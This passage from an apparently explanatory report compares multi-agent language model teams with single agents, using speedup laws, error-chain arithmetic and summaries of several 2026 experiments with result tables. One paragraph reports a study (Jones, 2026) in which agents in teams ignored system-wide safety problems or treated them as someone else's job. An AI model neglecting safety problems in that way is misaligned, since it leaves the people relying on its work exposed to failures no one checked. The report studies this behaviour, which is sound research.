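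This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of adding processors. If a financial report takes one agent 100 minutes, and 80 of those are spent on reading that other agents could share, then $p=0.8$. Five agents do the reading in 16 minutes and the planning and writing still take 20, so the report is ready in 36 minutes, a speedup of 2.78. Ten agents would raise the speedup to 3.57, and no number of agents could raise it above 5.

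The law assumes that the work divides evenly and that coordination takes no time, so it gives an upper limit on the speedup. It also assumes that the task is fixed. If a client would rather keep the deadline and have the extra agents read more filings, the speedup on the original report is the wrong measure.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the law holds for language models. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, but the details below come from the March preprint. The researchers gave teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 three coding projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a drawing. Each project had 20 subtasks, and they varied how many depended on each other.

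| Structure of the 20 subtasks | Fraction that agents can share | Limit with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 independent | 0.9 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 10 independent, 10 in a chain | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 16 interdependent | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, speedups followed the predicted order, with teams gaining most on the parallel projects and almost nothing on the serial ones. But Mieczkowski and colleagues report a speedup of only 2.19 on the parallel projects, well below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own did not fall significantly short.

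In a second experiment, the agents had to divide the work among themselves. The median speedup across all runs dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents sometimes edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work, or started subtasks that depended on code not yet written. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

Some of this overhead comes from the number of conversations. If every agent talks to every other, $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 pairs for five agents and 4,950 for a hundred. If one agent coordinates and the others talk only to it, there are $n-1$ pairs, which is 4 for five agents and 99 for a hundred. The self-organised teams did send many more messages, and they had more rounds in which agents talked without completing anything.

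Central assignment has a different weakness, which is that everyone waits for the slowest agent when each has a fixed share. The typical wait for the slowest member was 2.64 seconds per round with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams, where a fast agent could take over unfinished work. A coordinator can also become a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but this experiment couldn't test that because no agent did the coordinating. The centrally organised teams started with a correct division of the work, whereas a real orchestrator has to find one, pay for the tokens this uses, and sometimes gets it wrong.

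Shared infrastructure can reduce the problems caused by having no coordinator. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) describes a system in which agents claim tasks from a common queue, publish findings immediately and can see what every other agent is doing. On long coding tasks, it was up to 17.5 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative and up to 2.49 times as fast as the ordinary harness it extends. When both it and Claude Code had 120 minutes to rebuild whole programs, its test pass rate was up to 19.9 percentage points higher than Claude Code's, though their spending may have differed.

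Amdahl's law covers speed but not cost, and Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the cost of using a team could be steep. On the serial projects, teams with fixed assignments used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with every added member, but speed did not. A customer who needs an answer quickly may accept the extra cost on a highly parallel task, but on a serial task it saves almost no time.

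### Choosing among answers

A team can also give the same task to several workers and choose one of their answers. If worker $i$ solves the set of tasks $A_i$, a system that only chooses can't solve anything outside the union $A_1\cup A_2\cup\dots\cup A_k$, because each correct answer it returns comes from one of the workers.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. Worker A solves tasks 1 to 60, worker B solves 21 to 70, and worker C solves 36 to 75. If the team always picked a correct answer when at least one worker had it, it would solve 75 tasks, 15 more than worker A, the best of the three. But a team that needs two matching answers solves only tasks 21 to 70, for a total of 50, which is 10 fewer than worker A solves alone.

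A selector without the answer key can pick any answer on the 25 tasks from 36 to 60, because all three workers solve them. On the other 50 solvable tasks, at least one answer is wrong, and the selector has to recognise a right one. It must do so on more than 35 of them for the team to beat worker A. In programming, it can run tests to check the answers. Investment analysis often has no such check, so the team may fail many of the tasks that at least one worker solves.

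Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a related result for a single quality score. If each worker's quality has a ceiling, picking the best of their answers reaches the highest of those ceilings and no higher, though it may get there sooner. They had expected selection to do better than the best worker, but found a counterexample using Lean, a program that checks proofs. This limit applies to each task separately, so it doesn't contradict the example above. Across many tasks, selection can beat every individual worker because different workers may be best at different tasks.

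The value of a team that selects therefore depends on how differently its members fail. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the exact condition for a majority vote to be right on every task, which is that fewer than half the workers fail each one. They counted failures among 30 coding agents on 55 real software problems. The agents all came from one model family, Claude, in two sizes, with three kinds of feedback and five runs of each combination. In every round, there was at least one problem that none of the agents solved. A majority failed on 23 of the 55 problems, giving the vote an error rate of 42%. This was no better than the average worker's 36%, although the difference is within the margin of error. The larger model alone solved between 85% and 89% of the problems.

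This is a severe test because the pool had little diversity and half its members were much weaker. It is directly relevant to teams of copies, which the experiment suggests have the same weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether models from different companies fail differently enough, and that question remains open.

Copies can also get stuck on the same idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) found in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that agents tend to settle into one line of reasoning and stay there. On 23 hard mathematics problems, independent agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. A system that explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. The improvement from 35% to 78% is only about ten more problems, but it came from organisation and extra work, with the model unchanged.

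The union is a limit on choosing, and agents that work together can do more than choose. One may supply half an argument and another the correction it needs, so that the final solution is one that neither would have produced alone. Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, compared such teams with a perfect router, an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the results were:

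| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Strongest member with the same computation as the team | 58.7% |
| Perfect router over the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Self-organising team | 66.7% |

The teams had learned to organise their discussions from only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level knowledge questions. Giving the router more attempts from each member would raise its maximum score, so 59.0% is the limit for one set of answers, not for those models in general. The eight-point lead over the strongest member is stronger evidence for the teams because it was measured at equal computation.

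Gains varied widely between benchmarks and were largest where a team could tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning once it appeared. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between this ability and the improvement was 0.90. Recognising a good answer is therefore almost as important when agents discuss a problem as when they select from several answers.

### Errors along a chain

When agents work in sequence, each depends on what came before. If every one of $n$ steps must be right, each is right with probability $r$, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then the whole chain succeeds with probability $r^n$. With 20 steps that are each 98% reliable, this is

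$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

A third of the results are wrong, even though each step is almost always correct. With 50 steps, the chain succeeds 36% of the time.

The same calculation applies to a single agent that takes 20 steps. A team adds handoffs, which can also fail. If those 20 steps involve four handoffs and each preserves everything important 97% of the time, the chance of success falls from 67% to 59%. To outperform the single agent, the team's specialists have to be reliable enough at their own steps to more than make up for that loss.

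The formula also shows how much checking is worth. Suppose a checker catches a share $d$ of the errors and the agent then repeats the step, again with a success rate of $r$. If the checker never rejects correct work, each step now succeeds with probability

$$r+(1-r)\,d\,r.$$

With $r=0.98$ and a checker that catches 90% of errors, the 20-step chain succeeds 95% of the time. A checker that is a copy of the model that made the mistake tends to make the same mistake, and if it catches only 30% of errors, the chain succeeds 75% of the time. A modular system could use a different company's model as the checker, which may be one of the better uses for a mixed team.

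Adding agents to a team doesn't guarantee that any of them will check for problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) studied safety problems in two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to look for system-wide failures, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's job. Having agents criticise each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements.

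## Experiments that compare teams and single agents on the same model

The experiments below use the same model for every agent in a team and for the single agent it competes with, so any difference in results has to come from how the agents organise the work or how much of it they do. Attempts to keep the amount of work equal as well had mixed success.

### Four team layouts on six benchmarks

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. This paper is the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the preprint on scaling agent systems mentioned earlier, and most of the detail below comes from the preprint's latest version.

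The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent workers, a central orchestrator with workers, a peer debate, and a hybrid of the last two. Most teams had three workers. Anthropic retired one of the models before the researchers added the last two benchmarks, which leaves 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

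The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate under two of the layouts. On Finance Agent, for example, the orchestrated teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
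| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Peer debate did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and layouts, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, so without knowing the task, a customer would have no reason to expect a team to help.

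Records of the runs explain the two extremes. On Finance Agent, a lone agent searched the news, then the filings, and ran out of turns before it had searched widely enough. The orchestrated team had three agents working at the same time, one on the regulatory news, one on the filings and one on the effects on the company's operations. In PlanCraft, a lone agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team gave the lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the budget.

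Kim and colleagues also report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a central orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how many more wrong answers a team gives. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. The order of the layouts still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads the workers' results can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while the independent layout just joined the results together.

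The teams and single agents may not have had equal budgets. The paper describes equal limits on total iterations and equal reasoning tokens, but its appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations and a debating team 27 (three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round). They averaged 7.2 and 26.1 turns, respectively. Orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns and had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. If the teams did more work, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, and part of their gain on Finance Agent may come from extra searching.

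Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fit the total number of turns for $n$ agents with

$$2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent in a large team therefore has little left for its own reasoning. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size.

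Another 13 teams mixed models of different strengths on the web research benchmark. On average, mixed teams with a central orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher. Only one of the 13 combined models from different companies, so these results are weak evidence of how teams of rival frontier models would perform.

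### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The main claim of the paper is that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this capability saturation. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. Let $P$ be the single agent's success rate and $a$ the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The terms that set the threshold are

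$$0.040\,a-0.236\,P\,a.$$

The sum rises with team size when $P$ is below $0.040/0.236\approx0.17$ on the rescaled measure, and falls when $P$ is above it. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%.

This result is less certain than its precise value suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the term for extra agents being less useful at high success rates is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Agents in general still do significantly better on tasks where single agents do well (p = 0.004), as one would expect. Kim and colleagues count this as support for saturation, but it doesn't involve team size. Better support is that layouts prone to amplifying errors do worse when the single agent is already good, an effect that also remains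 significant (p = 0.030).

The same check did not support a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools. On WorkBench, which has the most tools of the six benchmarks, debating teams did slightly better than single agents.

The whole formula has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among results that the researchers held back when fitting it. A simpler formula that includes only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measurements add very little. The full formula is better at ranking layouts than at predicting scores. It identifies the best layout for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based only on capability. However, when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it ranked the hybrid layout first for all of them, and the hybrid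 was not the best layout for any.

The threshold did better in a separate test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The test covered only eight models on each benchmark, and each success rate came from 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The published version calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right. Developers can use it to identify when a team is unlikely to help, but it is a poor guide to how much a team will gain below the threshold.

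### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more tightly to test their prediction that a single agent should beat a team when it can use its whole context well. They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require linking several facts. From MuSiQue, they used only questions with four links.

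A single agent answered in one call with the whole thinking budget. Five team designs divided the same budget among their members:

- **Pipeline:** a planner breaks the question into steps, and workers do them in order.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
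- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The averages below cover all four models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Pipeline | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
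| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Teams win at 100 tokens, but no system can reason usefully with so few. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent always has the highest average. Its lead over the best team design shrinks from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000.

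Because that lead shrinks, one could object that the budgets are too small to show what teams are for. Ten thousand thinking tokens is tiny compared with what Anthropic's or Moonshot's teams of research agents use, and much of the purpose of such teams is to use more tokens than one context can hold. The table partly supports this objection, because the single agent stops improving early while most of the teams keep catching up.

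But a higher limit alone would probably not change the result on these questions. In a test of several Gemini versions with no limit on thinking, the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the pipeline. The models also left much of their budget unused. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on average when it worked alone and about 500 in the pipeline, by an approximate count. The bigger limitation is the type of task. These are short text questions with no tools and no large set of documents to read, so the experiment doesn't test a team that divides up hundreds of filings.

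The single agent didn't win everywhere. Debate beat it at all six token budgets on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main comparison. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of debate's advantage seems to have come from getting the model to think more.

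The two approaches often succeeded on different questions. Out of 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, only the pipeline on 72, and both on 265. The single agent scored 33% overall, and choosing the correct answer whenever either system had one would have raised the score to 39%. Tran and Kiela found that the pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but more often the pipeline strayed from the question.

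They also damaged the context on purpose, expecting this to narrow or reverse the single agent's lead. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, they masked, deleted or replaced words, or added irrelevant sentences. The single agent was ahead when they masked or randomly replaced 30% of the text, but the pipeline was ahead at 70%. The single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of deletion, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

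This only partly supports the prediction. Irrelevant sentences didn't make the team win, and they are the most realistic of the four kinds of damage, since a long search history is full of true but useless text. Real contexts rarely have 70% of their words replaced at random.

### Teams designed by software

Human researchers designed all of these teams, and may have designed them badly. Other systems search for a good team automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them against self-consistency with five samples. DyLAN ranks its agents and keeps the most useful ones, MAS-Zero revises its team for each question, ADAS and AFlow search for a good workflow written as code, and MaAS and MAS-Orchestra train a controller that chooses from a set of methods.

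The table shows the results with GPT-5, the strongest of the OpenAI models tested. In each row, the team is the most accurate of the six. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and HLE-Maths consists of the mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts.

| Benchmark | Vote over five samples | Cost | Best automatic team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
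| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% (MaAS) | $39 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% (DyLAN) | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% (MaAS) | $126 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% (MAS-Zero) | $1,288 |

Two other teams, MAS-Zero and ADAS, cost more than ten times as much as voting on GPQA-Diamond and were slightly less accurate. These costs include the search for a design. A company using ADAS could spread that expense over many later questions, so the comparison overstates what each ADAS answer would cost in regular use.

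Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that teams gained significantly only on HLE-Maths, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gains didn't always cost ten times as much. MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% with GPT-5 for $147, about a quarter more than voting cost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% for $249, while voting scored 26.2% for $244. On GPQA-Diamond with the same model, DyLAN was four points more accurate than voting and about a third cheaper. The Gemini results come from single runs on fewer than 170 questions, so they could be due to chance, but they don't fit the claim that voting is consistently better.

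Even voting was often poor value. One GPT-5 answer to each GPQA-Diamond question scored 87.1% and cost $7 in total. Voting added 0.2 points and cost more than six times as much, but it added 13 points on software repairs.

The more informative part of the paper examines what the automatically designed teams did, which was mostly a more expensive form of voting. In DyLAN, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously from the start in over 90% of cases, so they had nothing to discuss. With GPT-4o, giving every agent the generic role of "assistant" worked slightly better than making them physicists, chemists and biologists. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. MAS-Orchestra used debate more often on GPQA-Diamond than on HLE-Maths, although the mathematics problems are much harder.

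Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. In each of its 588 problems, the model gets tables of share prices over 30 days and the trades of two to six investors, and must work out which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. The calculations for each investor are independent until the final comparison. Five-sample voting with GPT-5 scored 57.0%, while MAS-Orchestra scored 63.0% at 1.9 times the cost.

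A team designed by hand scored 96.5% and cost only 16% more than voting. One agent turns the problem into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, an extractor agent finds the relevant prices and a calculator agent uses only those prices. An ordinary Python program runs these agents in parallel and makes the final comparison. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the same design improved the score from 26.1% to 36.1% and cost about a third as much as voting. With GPT-4o it made almost no difference, because the model still made too many mistakes finding prices and calculating.

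This is the largest gain from organisation in any of these experiments, even though the single agent already scored above 45% on the task. But the same researchers designed both the task and the team, and the team's structure is essentially the method for solving the task. The team also had a program to compare the results, while the single agent had to compare them in text. The experiment doesn't include a fairer comparison with one agent that could write and run code. It shows that breaking a task down correctly can improve results a great deal, but not that the work has to be divided among several agents.

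*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks with one model, GPT-4.1. It compared a single agent with six multi-agent workflows on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, with 3,302 tasks per run and three runs per system. All systems used the same tools and scoring. The single agent scored 76.65%. One workflow, EvoAgent, scored 79.70% and beat the single agent in every run. The other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent.

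Results varied widely between tasks. A debate workflow scored 9.67 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but 1.96 points lower overall, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. Another workflow, ChatEval, gained 22.25 points on a test of following precise instructions, but it also scored lower overall and used 4.34 times as many tokens. Fu and colleagues record token use but don't equalise it, so the extra tokens may explain part of these gains. The overall losses are stronger evidence against the teams, because they did worse despite using more tokens.

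### When a team beats a vote

The best evidence in favor of teams when computation is equal comes from a student workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to use extra computation with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

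One of the four was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model, called proposers, answer a question separately. Copies in the next layer each read all of those answers and write a new one. After a few layers, a final copy combines the last layer's answers. Unlike in a debate, copies read only the answers from the layer before, so the amount of text each one reads doesn't grow with every layer.

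| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The fourth method, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, did worse than a single answer. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated each method's processing time, including the time a chip needs to move the model's weights from memory. At comparable processing times, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7.

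Voting's accuracy levelled off at around 10 samples, so taking more samples would not have closed the gap. By the token formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi given earlier, a debate with four agents and two rounds uses about as many tokens as 14 samples, if half of a sample's tokens are written and half are read. A developer who can run only three samples is probably better off voting, but one who can run twenty has a reason to let the copies read each other's work.

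These margins are small, at 13 and 27 questions out of 1,000. The table also shows each method at its best setting, which the researchers chose using the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to adjust, while voting has only one, so they had more chances to score well by luck. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024 and was not trained in extended reasoning. Some of the gain from the extra layers may come from checking that a reasoning model would do on its own. That would help explain why the teams gained less in Tran and Kiela's experiment, where the models had such training.

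The team's design also mattered. Adding debaters helped up to a total of four, but adding rounds of debate did not help, and with two debaters it lowered accuracy. Mixture-of-agents was usually most efficient with one more proposer than layers. In both cases, the copies of the model were more useful for making independent attempts than for holding a long conversation.

### Which tasks suit a team

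Two of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks almost isolate the effect of the task. Single agents succeeded on 34.9% of Finance Agent and 34.4% of Terminal-Bench, so teams had almost the same room for improvement on both. Adding a central orchestrator raised the success rate by 80.8% on Finance Agent and lowered it by 19.2% on Terminal-Bench. Agents can separately research the topics in an analyst's question, but they usually can't split up a command-line task because each command changes the state of the machine that the next one runs on.

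To outperform a single agent, a team also needs its workers' summaries to preserve the details that later agents need. A short message can convey a revenue figure but not a visual impression. *MiroFlow* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for research agents, gives an example from the GAIA benchmark. One agent misread a low-resolution image, and the next accepted its conclusion because it had no access to the image details. A single agent still had those details in its context and could correct the mistake later. In the same set of tests, the team generally did better on samples from BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, while the single agent did better on GAIA.

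In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Kim and colleagues found only small losses on SWE-bench Verified, where one member of a team can largely repair a fault alone. Two agents building one program have to keep track of each other's changes.

A team gains more when its results are easy to check. Kim and colleagues estimate that layouts with some form of checking removed 22.7% of factual errors on average, and 31.4% on Finance Agent, where the answers are numbers that an orchestrator can compare. Web research is a borderline case because the searching divides well, but an orchestrator often can't tell whether a worker has found the right page. On web research, debate gained 9.2% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while the automatic teams that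 Jwalapuram and colleagues tested mostly did worse than a vote.

The benefit of extra computation depends on how difficult the questions are for the model. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often the model solved them in a single attempt. Adding 15 to 20 times the computation raised accuracy, averaged over all methods, by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones. But on HLE-Maths, where GPT-4o scored below 5% with every method, no team improved on voting. Teams seem to help most when the model can do each part of a task reasonably well but often fails at the whole.

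### From 2025 models to current ones

Almost all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and frontier models have improved a great deal since then. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the accuracy advantage of teams shrinks as models improve, while the cost difference grows. They attribute this to better long-context reasoning, memory and tool use, where dividing the work used to compensate for models' weaknesses. They recommend routing each request to a single agent or a team, depending on which suits it.

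Kim and colleagues' tests on newer models agree only partly. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models had the same score on a general index of capability, so the gain depended on how well each model did this task alone. A better model makes a single agent good enough for some tasks, but it may also make teams helpful on tasks that were previously hopeless.

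Two of the 2026 results described earlier fit this reading. GLM 5.2 scored above 45% on data-science competitions on its own and did worse when it delegated. GPT-6.1 Sol scored below 45% on hard mathematics problems and did better in a team. Starace's result for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions doesn't fit, because the model scored above 45% alone and still gained from a team. But the problems with that comparison make it weak evidence against the threshold.

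The exact figure of 45% is the result least likely to hold for newer models, because it depends on how well the models of 2025 coordinated with generic prompts that weren't tuned for each model. Labs have since begun to train models to manage subagents, which should make coordination more efficient and raise the success rate above which a team no longer helps. The losses on tasks like PlanCraft should last longer, because training can't make a serial task parallel. A better-trained orchestrator would avoid them by recognising such a task and giving it to one agent.

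## Teams of weaker models against one stronger model

Experiments in which every agent runs on the same model can't test whether a team of weaker models can outperform a stronger one. The patchwork hypothesis depends on such teams succeeding, because each member of the network it describes would be less capable than the best single model.

### An 8-billion-parameter team

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a single agent built on the 32-billion-parameter version. The team's orchestrator planned the work, passed steps to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, and kept short notes on each step instead of the full history. The single agents had the same tools. The scores below are with reasoning switched on for the orchestrator and the single agents.

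| Benchmark | Questions | 8B single agent | 8B team | 32B single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 165 | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 200 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 200 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team tied on GAIA, won on AIME by six problems, and lost narrowly on the other three benchmarks. But the AIME win has little to do with teamwork, because the orchestrator never called a subagent there. It made only five subagent calls across all of GPQA. Without the structured notes, the team's AIME score fell to 36.7%, the same as the 8B model scored by reasoning without tools. The win seems to come from the notes, which a single agent could also keep.

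The subagents contributed on GAIA and MuSiQue, but the 8B model alone answered only two fewer questions correctly than the team on each. The team did about as well as the 32B model mainly because the 32B model was barely better than the 8B model alone. The clearer benefit was speed. The team averaged 8.5 seconds per question, against 24.8 for the single 8B agent and 34.3 for the 32B agent, which both reprocessed their whole history at every step.

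Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so Żywot and colleagues are out of date when they describe the exam as unsolved and suggest that it is beyond current systems. The 32B model is therefore far from the frontier, and matching it doesn't show that small models can match a frontier model.

Reasoning helped the team more in the orchestrator than in the subagents. On GAIA, the team scored 12.7% with no reasoning, 15.8% when only the subagents reasoned, and 23.0% when only the orchestrator did. Once the orchestrator reasoned, replacing the 8B subagents with 1.7B ones made no difference, and 32B subagents added only 0.6 points. One question was about a line of dialogue in a video. Without reasoning, the orchestrator made 15 calls to a nonexistent video tool and ran out of turns. With reasoning,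 it detected that the tool was unavailable and found the line with one web search.

### The competence floor

An orchestrator must be capable enough to divide the task sensibly, write instructions that the workers can follow, detect useless results and determine when the work is finished. A model below some minimum level of ability at these tasks gains little from having helpers.

Lee, Cho and Choi (2025), in *MapCoder-Lite*, observe that existing multi-agent coding systems either rely on models with more than 30 billion parameters or fail when they run on small open ones. To fix this, they train a single 7B model on the reasoning of teams of larger models. This makes the small model capable enough to work in such a system, but that ability comes from the larger models.

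Wang and Huang tested models below the floor, although only as single agents. In one ordinary harness, the model never used a tool in 21 of 72 runs. When they turned off most of the completion checks in their own harness, the score fell by 0.152 out of 1, and telling the model in the prompt to check its work did not make up the difference. Small models can be unreliable at following such instructions.

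The minimum ability a team's models need also seems to rise with the difficulty of the task, since every GPT-4o team failed on the mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Judging by the 1.7B subagents, workers seem to need less ability than the orchestrator. Small models can orchestrate too, even with frontier models as their workers, but they need training for it.

### Harnesses written by a stronger model

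A strong model can also organise a weak one's work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini without changing its weights. The tasks came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers and could revise its harness any number of times before the harness was tested on 3,900 questions.

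Without a harness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 48.8% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 76.3% across 57 harnesses and scored 91.2% with the best one.

To see where the gain came from, we can compare harnesses written by GPT-5.5 with those that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for itself.

| Builder of the harness | BigToM | Hi-ToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 56.9% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 48.8% |
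| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.1% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 47.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 80.3% | 84.2% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The weak model achieved half of the average gain with a harness it built itself. Most of that came from BigToM, where the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, which a few coded rules can determine. On the harder MuMA-ToM, which involves several people's beliefs about each other's goals, the weak model's harness added almost nothing, while the one built by the stronger GPT-5.5 added 39 points.

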